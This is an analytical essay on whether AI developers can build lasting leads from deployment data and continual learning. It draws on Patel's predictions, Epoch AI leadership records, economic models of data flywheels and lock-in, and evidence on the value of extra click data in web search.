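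Continual learning would create that expense. After a year of corrections, the wholesaler's agent would know which costs go to Leeds and which suppliers tend to bill twice. Patel compares replacing it to firing an employee with months of knowledge about the company and training a new one from scratch. He expects large firms to foresee this and try to avoid it. But they may have to choose between depending on one AI supplier and doing without an agent that improves with use.

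Such lock-in comes from within-user learning, while a widening gap in capability comes from across-user learning. Five developers could have equally good models while each had customers who would find it too hard to leave. Only a new wholesaler would be free to choose among the five. Conversely, one developer might be far ahead, with customers who could easily leave but stay because every alternative is worse.

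Both situations allow a developer to charge more, so high profit margins don't show which one exists. A better test would be to give several developers' models the accounts of a firm that none of them had worked for. If the market leader's model did best, it would have an advantage in capability. If it did better only at firms where it had worked for months, the advantage would come from familiarity with those firms.

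Patel's comparison with an employee may also exaggerate how hard it would be to switch. If agents become good at learning on the job, a replacement will learn quickly too. The wholesaler could also give its stored corrections to the new agent to study before the old one stopped work, an advantage most new employees don't have. Switching would be hardest if the wholesaler had kept no such records and the lessons existed only in weights controlled by the old developer.

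Lock-in could weaken the flywheel, which relies on customers moving to the best model. If switching is hard, a developer that overtakes the leader will win new customers but few established ones, whose work will keep training the old leader's model. Lock-in therefore protects whichever developer had the most customers when agents began to learn on the job, even if its model is no longer the best. It also protects smaller developers, because the leader can't easily take their customers or the data those customers produce.

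## The case that rivals keep pace, and the record so far

Patel argued in his December 2025 essay that no developer would gain a runaway lead, eight months before he predicted that the returns to being ahead would accelerate. He expected rivals to copy each advance in continual learning, and he thought each extra deployed agent would teach a model less than the one before. He also noted that earlier supposed flywheels had hardly weakened competition. He did accept that deployment might improve models, and he liked the researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that agents might do jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model.

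### Copying the method without the data

Patel compares continual learning to in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. OpenAI's GPT-3 showed how powerful in-context learning could be, and developers are still improving it. Patel expects continual learning to follow the same pattern, in which one developer makes some initial progress, competitors try the product and work out how it functions, and they soon release something slightly better. He thought a first version might appear in 2026, but that learning on the job as well as a person does could take another five to ten years.

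OpenAI's breakthrough with reasoning models is a good precedent, because it gave the company a lead of only about six months. OpenAI released the first of these models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. By the end of March 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had overtaken the best of them on an index of general capability kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation.

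But Google didn't need OpenAI's customers to catch up. Developers can teach a model to reason using problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics and code, and any developer can produce such problems. By contrast, if wholesalers' clerks have spent six months correcting one developer's deployed accounts agent, a rival that copies the learning method still doesn't have their corrections. Copying the method therefore protects competition only if the rival can manage with fewer corrections.

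Patel thinks it can. He says the first thousand consultant agents would each learn "a ton" from deployment, and the next thousand would learn less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. He guesses that the gains might follow a power law, so that each tenfold increase in agents would remove the same fraction of the remaining errors. Suppose that fraction is 20%, and a developer with 10,000 accounting agents misfiles 10 of every 100 invoices. With 100,000 agents it would misfile 8, and with a million, 6.4. The biggest developer would always be somewhat better, but each improvement would be smaller than the last and require ten times as many agents.

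Much of what the later agents learn may also be useless to anyone else. Patel describes a biologist who must decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell). How the dots look depends on how her lab prepares its slides, so a lesson from her lab may not help another lab, just as the Leeds depot rule doesn't help the bakery chain.

Patel's argument is weaker for problems that are rare but general. A new type of invoice fraud might appear once in a million invoices, and the developer with the most agents would probably see it first. What it learned would be useful at every firm. Patel leaves open whether consulting has many cases like this, but accounting surely has some.

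Patel also points out that people had expected flywheels from users' chats with AI systems and from synthetic data (training material that models generate), but competition still became fiercer. He suggests that poached staff, rumours or reverse engineering may have cancelled out any runaway advantage, though he calls this only a "prior", or starting assumption.

### Whether the two essays can both be right

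Patel doesn't return to any of these arguments in his August 2026 predictions for the Dwarkesh Podcast, but some of what he says there is compatible with them. For example, the lock-in he predicts doesn't require any developer to have a better model than its rivals.

His claim that the returns to being ahead will accelerate is harder to reconcile. It may apply only once continual learning works well. In December, Patel agreed with Nadella that fully solved continual learning would be "game set match" if it dropped "out of nowhere", but he argued that it wouldn't arrive like that. If it improves in steps, the leader's rivals will be only a step behind, and they will be learning from their own customers. The leader could pull away only if continual learning worked well for it long before it worked for the others.

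A more promising reconciliation is that the leader keeps moving on to harder jobs, such as wholesalers' year-end accounts. By then, its agent may learn little from extra invoices, but it learns a great deal from the first thousand sets of year-end accounts. The leader could therefore face diminishing returns in every job and still learn quickly overall.

Even so, a rival that reaches the same standard six months later gets its own first thousand sets of accounts. The lead would grow only if learning from year-end accounts helped the leader reach the next job sooner, and Patel doesn't argue that it would. His August essay gives good reasons to expect customers to become stuck with their suppliers, but little reason to abandon his December view of capability.

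### Who has led since 2024

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. The scale is arbitrary; Epoch set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, and no model has come close to that since. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI often overtook itself, as when GPT-5 took the lead from o3-pro, so the contest was less open than The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* makes it sound by describing the lead as changing hands 17 times.

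If we count companies instead of models, the lead changed hands nine times in those 28 months, by the dates in Epoch AI's September 2026 list. OpenAI held it for about 80% of that time, and its last three periods in front each lasted roughly six or seven months. Before June 2026, no rival kept the lead for more than twelve weeks. Patel's claim that the big three rotate "around the podium" every month or less may be true of the top three places, but it isn't true of first place.

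OpenAI usually led, which is consistent with a data flywheel. The size of its lead matters more, because a strong flywheel should have widened it for as long as OpenAI stayed in front. Just before a competitor overtook it in March 2025, November 2025 and June 2026, OpenAI was ahead of the next company by 0.9, 3.4 and 4.0 points respectively. The lead grew, but four points is only about three and a half months of progress at the recent rate, and a single release from Google or Anthropic erased the lead each time.

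The scores are also too uncertain to support much of a trend. Epoch counts any new top score as a change of leader, however small the margin, and recalculates old scores as new results come in. The earlier edition of its data has OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro still leading in June 2026, while the later one has Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ahead by less than a point.

The lead has kept changing hands since then. OpenAI retook it with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By late October, Astra was sharing first place with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Google was closer to the frontier than at any time since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored a record 174, five points above Astra's revised score of 169 (Bogaart, Mantell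 and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That margin equals about four months of progress.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 took first place on a second index from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. About a week later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra moved into second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three companies therefore held the top three places.

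Competition is also close on tests that resemble office work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes benchmarks in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, on which models score between 60% and 90%. On some of them, as little as three percentage points separate the top 15 models. If Reed is right, developers badly need deployment data in these fields, so a large lead there would be good evidence for a flywheel, but none is visible yet.

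A developer can keep pace for years while staying a few months behind the frontier. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Rivals that stay this close prevent anyone from building a large lead, but customers who want the very best model still have few suppliers to choose from.

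### Whether the most used developer leads

If data from users were decisive, the developers that reach the most people should have the best models. This is hard to test with published user numbers, because some companies count weekly users of a chatbot and others count monthly users of an assistant built into several apps, so the table gives each developer's main route to users. The index scores are for models released by early August 2026, with newer scores in brackets. The last column comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from a Chinese technology news site, reported the Arena results.

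| Developer | Main route to users | Best score on Epoch's index | Best Arena rank, 16–22 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, and its coding agent Codex | 161.7 (November: 169) | Outside the top ten |
| Google | Search, Android and the Gemini app | 154.6 (October: 166) | 1st |
| Anthropic | Mainly businesses and programmers | 162.5 (November: 174) | 5th |
| Meta | WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook | 154.3 | 4th |
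| xAI | The social network X | 153.9 | Outside the top ten |
| Moonshot (China) | The Kimi chatbot and open-weight models | 157.3 | 22nd |

A company's reach alone seems to be a poor guide to the capability of its models. Meta can put an assistant in front of billions of people, yet in August its best model was about eight points, or seven months of progress, behind Anthropic's. Google had as many users in August, when it trailed badly, as in October, when it had nearly caught up. Revisions to the scale account for a few points of Google's rise, but a new generation of models explains the improvement much better than a sudden increase in user data.

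Moonshot is even harder to reconcile with the flywheel. It scored higher than Meta and xAI in August, although it lets anyone download many of its models. When a firm runs one of these on its own machines, Moonshot doesn't see the requests or corrections. Epoch warns that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, so the scores may overstate Moonshot's lead.

OpenAI's Arena result is also surprising. The company had no model in that week's top ten, where Google took the first three places and Meta and Anthropic took the rest. ChatGPT gives OpenAI an enormous supply of conversations, so if any data flywheel were already strong, it should have helped OpenAI write answers that people prefer. Although Arena votes measure what people like rather than how capable a model is, a thumbs-up in a chatbot records the same kind of preference.

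A flywheel could still form around paid work. Anthropic reaches far fewer members of the public than Google or Meta, but its customers use its models for long programming tasks, which may be more useful for training than casual conversation. Programmers routinely correct an agent's code, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday poem rarely reports whether the recipient enjoyed it. If the advantage depends on the number of useful corrections, Anthropic might have been ahead all along.

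### What past competition can't settle

The main weakness in this record is that the models in it learned very little from deployment after their release. Developers could train the next model on old conversations, but a correction might take months to have any effect. These slow flywheels failed to reduce competition, which is decent evidence that having more users isn't enough, but weak evidence about a model that improves every day from its customers' work. Patel's August predictions are about that kind of model.

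Differences in computing power and talent could also hide the effect of data. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that xAI used more than seven times as much computing to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored about three points higher. OpenAI may have made up the difference with better data, but it may equally have had better methods or better researchers. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and only about 10% to China, so the fact that the Chinese developer Moonshot trails the American leaders may have little to do with the data it gets from customers.

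A flywheel might have been working while competitors spent enough to offset it. Patel remarks that top AI researchers are worth billions of dollars to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. If Meta could return to the frontier by hiring them, the gap between companies would close whether or not user data helped the leader. Rivals would then keep pace only while they could afford to, which is a less reassuring reason to expect competition than the one Patel gave in December.

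Comparing different types of work within the same companies would remove some of these problems. Mathematics problems are easy to generate without customers, whereas programming agents produce a steady supply of corrections. If deployment data help, the developer with the most programming customers should do better at programming than its overall ability would suggest. Lee found that Astra led Fable 5.1 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed it in software engineering by 164 to 167. A flywheel in programming could explain this result if Anthropic had the more useful programming data, but so could Anthropic putting more of its effort into code.

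## When a data lead grows and when it fades

Suppose one developer's accounting agent has four times as many customers as its rival's. Three years later it might have eleven times as many, or the two might be almost level. The outcome depends as much on how many customers will switch suppliers for a slightly better agent as on how much the extra data improves the agent.

### Two developers charging the same price

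Both developers charge the same price, and each retrains its agent every year using only the previous year's deployment data. An agent trained on *D* units of data has quality *D*ᵇ, so the exponent *b* measures how strongly quality depends on data. If *b* is 0.3, four times as much data makes an agent about 1.5 times as good.

The ratio of the developers' market shares equals the ratio of their agents' quality raised to the power *t*, which measures how strongly customers respond to quality. If *t* is 4, an agent 1.5 times as good attracts about five times as many customers. A developer with *r* times its rival's customers gets *r* times its rival's data, so a share ratio of *r* this year becomes *r*ᵇᵗ next year. The lead grows if *bt* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

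| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *bt* = 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.19 |
| *bt* = 1.2 | 4 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| *bt* = 1.2, and each developer can use half of the other's data | 4 | 1.63 | 1.21 | 1.08 |

Diminishing returns alone don't make a lead fade. When *b* is 0.3, doubling the data improves the agent by only 23%, yet the lead reaches 11 to 1 if enough customers switch over small differences in quality. Patel's argument that the millionth agent learns very little is incomplete without a claim about how customers respond to such differences.

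His conclusion may still be right for invoices. Suppose again that ten times as many agents would cut mistakes by 20%. If we define quality as the number of invoices filed per mistake, ten times the data makes the agent 1.25 times as good. A ten-to-one lead would last only if that improvement attracted ten times as many customers, which requires a *t* of just over 10. Few wholesalers would care that much whether an agent misfiled 8 invoices in 100 or 10, but they might care that much about the mistakes of an agent that approves payments.

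### Why a little copying goes a long way

Now suppose each developer can use half of the other's data, perhaps by training on the other agent's outputs. The leader starts with 4 units of data and gains half a unit, for a total of 4.5. Its rival starts with 1 unit and gains 2, for a total of 3. The 4-to-1 lead in data shrinks to 1.5 to 1.

Copying triples the rival's data but adds only an eighth to the leader's. Customers still magnify the remaining difference, so with *bt* at 1.2, the data ratio of 1.5 becomes a share ratio of 1.63. But copying shrinks the lead each year by more than customers enlarge it, so the share ratio falls to 1.21 the next year and keeps falling.

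If each developer can use a fraction *c* of the other's data, a small lead grows only if

*bt* > (1 + *c*) / (1 − *c*).

If each developer can use half of the other's data, a lead grows only when *bt* exceeds 3. When *bt* is 1.2, being able to use a tenth of the other's data is enough to make any lead shrink, though slowly. Copying also limits how large a lead can become. If *bt* were 4 and each developer could use half of the other's data, a 4-to-1 lead would grow but level off at about 9 to 1.

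### Buying data with low prices

A developer that is short of data can also sell below cost to get more of it, an option the example rules out by keeping prices equal. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models this kind of competition, and the RAND Journal of Economics published a later version of the paper in 2023.

An incumbent and an entrant compete on price in every period. The value of a firm's product to a customer is *s* + *f*(*N*), where *s* is its standalone quality and *f*(*N*) is what the firm has learned from *N* periods of sales. For an AI developer, *s* would cover everything that comes from computing power, research and public text, while *f* would cover what deployment adds. Learning stops at some maximum, *F*. Once both firms have reached theirs, the entrant wins if and only if

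*s*ₑ + *F*ₑ ≥ *s*ᵢ + *F*ᵢ,

where the subscripts stand for entrant and incumbent. By then it no longer matters which firm has had more customers, only which has the better finished product.

Before that point, firms also compete over what they could still learn. Hagiu and Wright's condition has the same form, but with *F* replaced by

*L* = (1 − *δ*)[*f*(*N*) + *δf*(*N* + 1) + *δ*²*f*(*N* + 2) + …].

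This is the average value of a firm's learning if it wins every period from now on. Later periods count for less because *δ*, the value of next year's money relative to this year's, is below 1.

For example, suppose an incumbent's accounts agent has finished learning, which adds £10 a year to its value for each customer. An entrant's agent has no data yet but is otherwise equally good, and it has a better learning method. Its learning would be worth £8 a year after one year of sales and £14 a year after two. If *δ* is 0.9, *L* is 10 for the incumbent and about 12 for the entrant, so the entrant wins customers immediately, even though its product is worse at first. It charges £10 below cost in the first year, £2 below cost in the second, and £4 above cost every year after that. If *δ* were 0.5, the later profits wouldn't justify the early losses, and the incumbent would keep the market.

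A data lead is therefore less secure than it looks if a rival can learn more from the same customers and has enough money to wait. A small start-up might not have the money, but Google or Meta could probably afford a few years of losses on an accounts agent.

Hagiu and Wright also consider an S-shaped learning curve, on which a firm learns almost nothing from its earliest records, a lot from the next ones, and little from the last. If neither firm has yet learned anything useful, moving both the same distance along the curve, perhaps through better learning technology, favours the leader, which reaches the steep part first. Once both are on the steep part, the same move favours the entrant, because the leader has less time left to benefit from being ahead. Better methods of continual learning might therefore help the most widely used developer at first and its rivals later.

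In the basic version of the model, one firm serves every customer, and whoever wins the first period wins every later one. The AI market has instead had several developers selling at once and frequent changes of leader. Hagiu and Wright suggest that a losing firm might stay in business hoping for a technological discovery that puts it ahead. New AI models have changed *s* so often that they may have mattered more than what developers learned from customers.

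### Why shared lessons earn the leader more

The same condition decides which firm wins, whether firms learn from all their customers together or from each one separately. But the winner earns more when firms learn from all their customers together, as long as the loser still has something to learn.

If the wholesaler is one of thousands of customers whose corrections feed a shared model, its choice barely affects what either developer learns, so it can take the best deal available this year. With within-user learning, its choice determines which agent learns about the Leeds depot. If it chooses the leader, the rival will have learned nothing about its habits by next year and will make a weaker offer. The rival's offer limits what the leader can charge, so a wholesaler that foresees this will ask the leader for a discount now.

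Patel expects large firms to foresee lock-in, so they should be able to get some compensation for it in advance. Customers who look only at this year's deal would get none. In Hagiu and Wright's model, these customers' short-sightedness lets the winner earn as much as it would from across-user learning.

Company-specific models fit the within-user case. In the talk slides *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, Hagiu (2024) notes that a customised model can improve as a company uses it without passing anything to the developer's general model. Hagiu asks whether a data portability rule could make such a model easier to leave, and points out that activity logs may contain the provider's data as well as the customer's.

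A developer can keep customers even if its model learns nothing from them. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that builds a product on a developer's model and gradually learns that model's strengths and failings. This experience makes it cheaper to keep adapting the same model than to start on a rival's, so the developer can keep the company's business even though the underlying model never improves in the analysis. This is harder if the company can apply its experience to other models.

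### When customers' expectations decide the winner

A customer choosing an agent for the next five years might care what other customers will choose. If everyone else picks the same developer, its agent will have more data to learn from. Customers might then stay with the incumbent because each expects the others to stay, even though they would all be better off if they all switched to the entrant.

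Data don't create this problem when customers can switch freely each year and use a finished product, because they can compare what is available now. Hagiu and Wright find that expectations matter when a product keeps improving while customers use it, or when customers pay once for a product they will use for years. Expectations also matter when a product, even a free one, combines across-user and within-user learning. An accounts agent could meet all of these conditions except the single payment, and Cursor's frequent updates already improve the product while customers use it.

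To see how the two kinds of learning interact, suppose an incumbent and an entrant each offer a free agent, and neither agent has any data yet. The entrant's agent starts out £2 a year better for the wholesaler. Lessons from all customers would add £6 a year to an agent's value for the wholesaler, and lessons about the wholesaler would add £3 after a year of use. If everyone expects everyone else to choose the incumbent, the wholesaler should choose it too. Choosing the entrant for good would mean giving up the £6, and switching later would mean losing what the first agent had learned about the wholesaler. With *δ* at 0.9, the entrant's agent would have to be at least £2.70 a year better to be sure of winning.

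This obstacle would disappear if either kind of learning were worth nothing. Hagiu and Wright (2021) say in *Data-enabled learning*, a shorter article for the consultancy Oxera, that consumers often don't understand how other people's use improves a product, so they compare only what is on offer today. That makes them easier for an entrant to attract. A company choosing software for its accounts department is more likely to ask which supplier will have the most data in three years, so expectations could protect a leading developer more in business software than in consumer products.

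### How forced sharing can soften competition

Requiring the leader to share its data could help rivals catch up, much as copying did in the two-developer example, where even a little was enough to reverse a growing lead. But an entrant that expects to receive the data has less reason to compete for customers in the meantime.

Suppose the incumbent has finished learning from its deployment data, and this learning makes its agent worth £10 a year more to each customer. The entrant has learned nothing, but could learn as much from one year of sales. Apart from learning, the entrant's agent is worth £5 a year more than the incumbent's. Without data sharing, the entrant charges £5 below cost in the first year to make up for its missing data. From the second year, it has the better agent and charges £5 above cost.

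Now suppose a regulator announces that the incumbent must hand over its data at the end of the first year. The entrant will get the data whether or not it wins customers, so it stops selling below cost. The incumbent wins the first year and can charge £5 above cost. After the handover, customers get the same deal they would have got without the rule, so in this case the rule just costs each of them £5.

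If the entrant's agent were instead worth £3 less to customers even with the same data, the entrant could never profit from selling below cost. The incumbent could charge £13 above cost indefinitely. Sharing the data would cut that markup to £3, saving each customer £10 a year, though the incumbent would still win every sale.

Hagiu and Wright conclude that forced data sharing helps customers when the entrant is far enough behind, but can harm them when the entrant was prepared to spend money to enter the market. Even when customers are harmed, the total value for firms and customers combined does not fall. For AI, this makes forced sharing more attractive as a remedy for a large lead than as a precaution while several well-funded developers are competing hard.

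Xu and colleagues find a similar problem with rules that require openness, meaning the information, tools and rights that make a model easier to adapt. A developer may charge a low fee early on so that companies gain experience with its model and stay. If a rule forces the developer to be fully open, companies can more easily adapt a rival's model too, and the developer may give up on keeping them, which removes its reason to charge a low fee. The higher fee can discourage companies from adapting the model at all, although this problem can disappear if they can take their experience with them when they switch models.

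Rivals might also share data voluntarily, but competition makes this difficult. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026) notes that firms serving similar customers have the most useful data for each other but also compete for those customers. If two developers' accounts agents improve equally, neither developer gains market share. However, in the model in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026), firms can share part of their data and give different amounts, and there is always a contract that leaves all of them better off than not sharing. A developer that hopes to dominate the market might still refuse, because equal gains would mean giving up that chance.

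*Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026) compares firms that learn only from their own deployments with firms that pool what they learn. In its analysis, how long firms keep learning also affects whether the pooling lasts.

Privacy rules, unlike data sharing, can preserve an incumbent's lead. Hagiu and Wright's Oxera article gives the extreme case of an incumbent that has already learned everything it can. A rule that lets customers withhold their data doesn't hurt this incumbent, but it stops the entrant from catching up. If regulators restrict training on deployment data after one developer has built a large lead, they could inadvertently protect that lead.

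### Does extracting more data tip the market?

In the preprint Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, claim to have found a threshold beyond which a data flywheel produces a monopoly. Their model has several developers, each with a stock of data *D* that changes at the rate

*ηQ* − *μD*.

Here *Q* is how much customers use the developer's model, *η* is the rate at which the developer turns use into training data, and *μ* is the rate at which data go out of date. Zhang and Zhang argue that if *η*/*μ* is above about 1.5, even the smallest lead will grow until one developer has the whole market. They warn that the industry is moving towards this threshold as developers get better at learning from users.

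They derive the threshold from this condition for a lead to grow:

(*ηQ* / *μD*) × *θ*(1 − 1/*N*) × *γ*(1 − *α*) > *δ*₂.

*N* is the number of developers, and *θ* measures how strongly customers respond to capability, as *t* does in the two-developer example. *γ*(1 − *α*) measures how much data improves a model. Zhang and Zhang describe *δ*₂, on the right, as the force that pulls developers back together.

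However, *η* and *μ* cancel out. Zhang and Zhang apply the condition at a steady state, where each developer's stock of data is constant. Under their equation, *ηQ* then equals *μD*, so the fraction *ηQ*/*μD* is always 1. If every developer doubles the amount of data it extracts, every stock doubles, and a developer with 10% more data than its rivals still has 10% more. Steady growth in use would make the fraction larger than 1, but *η* would still cancel out.

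The inconsistency appears in Zhang and Zhang's own numbers. With four developers, *θ* = 2.5, *γ* = 1.3 and *α* = 0.35, the left side of the condition is about 1.58 at any extraction rate. This exceeds *δ*₂, which is 0.6, so the condition implies that the market always tips. Yet they describe their baseline, in which *η*/*μ* is 1.2, as stable.

This doesn't mean a monopoly is coming, because the right side of the condition also has a problem. Zhang and Zhang earlier define *δ*₂ as an extra rate at which a developer's model loses value when it falls behind, and elsewhere describe it as part of a "death spiral". Since *δ*₂ should push developers further apart, it can't also be what pulls them back together.

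Their simulations show the market tipping when *η*/*μ* passes about 1.5. They say the simulations use only the mechanisms in the equations, but the condition they derived can't explain the result.

The extraction rate could still matter if it changed how much a model's capability depends on data. In Zhang and Zhang's equations, data and computing power complement each other, so a developer with plenty of data gains more from extra computing. More extraction would then make data less important. Data's weight in production is 65% when a developer has equal amounts of both, in the model's units, and falls to 54% with ten times the data and the same computing power. The lower weight would make tipping less likely, contrary to their claim.

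A better version of the claim would include data that every developer already has. If the two developers with 4 units and 1 unit of deployment data also have 5 units of public data each, their totals are 9 and 6, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. If both then extract ten times as much from their deployment data, the totals become 45 and 15, and the ratio doubles to 3 to 1. Better extraction now helps the leader because deployment data make up a larger share of what each model learns from.

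Zhang and Zhang say that competition was easier when models learned mainly from public data, but their equation for *D* leaves public data out. If Reed is right that almost no public records exist for most jobs, developers in those fields start with little shared data to keep their capabilities close. The leader in accounting could then have a more secure lead than the leader in a field with many public examples.

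Extraction also matters when one developer is better at it than another. If *bt* is 0.5 and one developer captures twice as many useful corrections from each customer, the two developers would settle at a share ratio of 2 to 1, even if they started level. The better collector's lead would last but not keep growing. A rule that cut every developer's extraction by the same proportion would leave that lead unchanged, unless the developers also had a lot of common data.

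### What needs measuring

Predicting whether a particular lead will grow would require estimates of several quantities, ideally for one kind of work at a time.

| Quantity | What favours the leader | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of extra data (*b*) | Large amounts of data still improve the agent noticeably | Train the same model on a tenth, half and all of the records, then compare how useful customers find the results |
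| Customers' response to quality (*t*) | Small improvements attract many customers | Track spending after one model overtakes another at a similar price |
| Copying (*c*) | Rivals can use very little of what the leader learns | Train a rival's model with and without the leader's outputs |
| Common data | Developers have few other records of the job | Test models on the job before they learn from any deployment |
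| Extraction from each customer | The leader captures more corrections than its rivals | Count how many of the clerk's changes reach each developer |
| Lessons that carry over | One firm's corrections improve the agent at other firms | Test the agent at firms that supplied no data |
| Remaining scope to learn | The leader's learning curve is still rising and a rival's isn't steeper | Compare how much each developer's agent improves with the same new records |

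Estimates of *b* need particular care, because accuracy can be a poor guide to value. *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright's companion article for Oxera, uses the example of Mobileye, which makes collision-warning systems for drivers. A moderate amount of driving data might make such a system 90% accurate, but reaching 99.99% might take far more. The extra data would seem to achieve little on a graph of accuracy, yet the last few percentage points could save lives. For an accounts agent, the equivalent might be becoming accurate enough that a wholesaler no longer needs a clerk to check every invoice.

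The speed at which data go out of date also matters, but it affects a lead in stored data differently from a lead in customers. Hagiu and Wright argue that a firm can't build a lasting advantage on data that quickly lose their relevance. This is true of stored data, because if last year's corrections are useless, a developer that has lost its customers has lost its lead as well. But a developer that still has four times as many customers as its rival will also collect four times as many new corrections. If *bt* is above 1, rapid ageing can even make its lead grow faster, because the data its rival collected when they were closer in size no longer count.

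The amount of copying, meaning the share of the leader's data that a rival can use, may be the most important quantity to measure accurately, because a small difference in it can determine whether the lead grows or shrinks. With *bt* at 1.2 and a 4-to-1 lead, a rival that can use 5% falls further behind, while one that can use 15% starts to catch up.

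## How quickly extra usage data stops helping

Economists have measured the return to extra user data most carefully in web search. When someone types a query and clicks a link, the search engine records which result the person wanted, much like the clerk's correction of a misfiled invoice. Google has far more of these records than Microsoft's Bing, but maintains that the extra data makes only a modest difference.

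### What Google's clicks would do for Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used Bing's logs to estimate how much Google's records would help Bing in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. They followed 43,991 queries that Bing had not received in the previous year, tracking each for twelve months and measuring the quality of results by how often people clicked the top one. Clicks can change for reasons unrelated to what Bing has learned. For example, people who look up a news story on the day it breaks may click more than those who only want to check a date later. Allcott and colleagues therefore counted only changes that came from Bing putting a different result first.

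They write the click rate *r* after *n* searches for the same query as

*r* = *α* + *β*(*n*¹⁻ᶿ − 1) / (1 − *θ*),

where *α* is the starting rate, *β* is the value of extra data and *θ* measures how fast the returns diminish. If *θ* were exactly 1, every doubling of searches would add the same amount. Their estimate is 0.95, which is close to that. Going from one search to 5,000 raises a query's click rate by 6.1 percentage points, while going from 300 to 1,900 adds only 1.5.

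Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's average click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. By their formula, doubling Bing's own data would add about 0.6 percentage points. In the two-developer example, this would make *b* about 0.04, so a lead would grow only if *t*, customers' sensitivity to quality, were above 27.

Search users seem far less sensitive than that. Allcott and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 2,354 people, nearly all of them Google users, and offered some of them $10 to use Bing for two weeks. For part of this group, a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results. People noticed the results were worse, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop could have been chance, though the true effect might be as large as nine points.

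Allcott and colleagues simulated a rule that gave Bing all of Google's click data. Google's share stayed at 89%, and the average user gained one cent a year. Unfamiliarity with Bing mattered much more. A third of the Google users who accepted payment to try Bing kept it when they were free to choose again. The researchers estimate that Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% if people knew how good it was, paid attention to their settings and could switch without effort.

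The researchers call their analysis of returns to data more speculative than the rest of their work. The analysis relies on new queries, few of which ever become popular, so applying the result to common queries means extrapolating. A click on the top result is also a crude measure of a search's value to the user. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research and another had done litigation consulting for Google, so the group at least had past ties to both sides.

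### Why rare queries keep rewarding scale

Suppose that 60% of people who search for a phrase want one page and 40% want another. A search engine that puts the most-clicked page first will choose the wrong one about 27% of the time after nine clicks, about 2% of the time after 99, and almost never after 999. An engine with about ten times as many users as its rival therefore has a large advantage on a phrase where it gets 99 clicks and the rival gets nine, but almost no advantage on a more popular phrase where it gets 9,990 and the rival gets 999. As an engine grows, its returns diminish but don't stop altogether, because it begins to collect enough clicks on rarer phrases.

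*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) tested how the amount of click data affects search results at Cliqz, a small search engine based in Munich. In April 2020 Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results using twelve different amounts of click data, from everything it had down to a thousandth of it. Human judges then rated results for 493 queries without knowing which search engine they came from.

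Cliqz's results for popular queries stopped improving at about 20% of its data and were about as good as Google's. Its results for rare queries were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all its data. Each rare query appeared only about once a week, but together they made up 95% of distinct queries and 74% of searches.

The experiment probably understates the value of data. Klein and colleagues shrank every click count by the same proportion, but a smaller engine's counts would also be noisier. They also kept an algorithm tuned on the full data. But they couldn't give Cliqz more data than it had, so they don't know whether it would ever have matched Google on rare queries. Google may have had a better algorithm for those queries. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

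Klein and colleagues conclude that making large search engines share data is necessary for more competition, though probably not sufficient. Allcott and colleagues expect data sharing to achieve very little. The two results can be reconciled because Bing is much larger than Cliqz. Klein's judges found Bing's results for rare queries much better than Cliqz's. Google's data might therefore greatly improve a tiny search engine but barely improve one that already has millions of users.

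If AI follows the same pattern, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could keep their models about equally capable despite having quite different numbers of customers, while a start-up with a few hundred customers would struggle to catch up. Deployment data would then keep frontier capability among a few companies rather than concentrate it in one.

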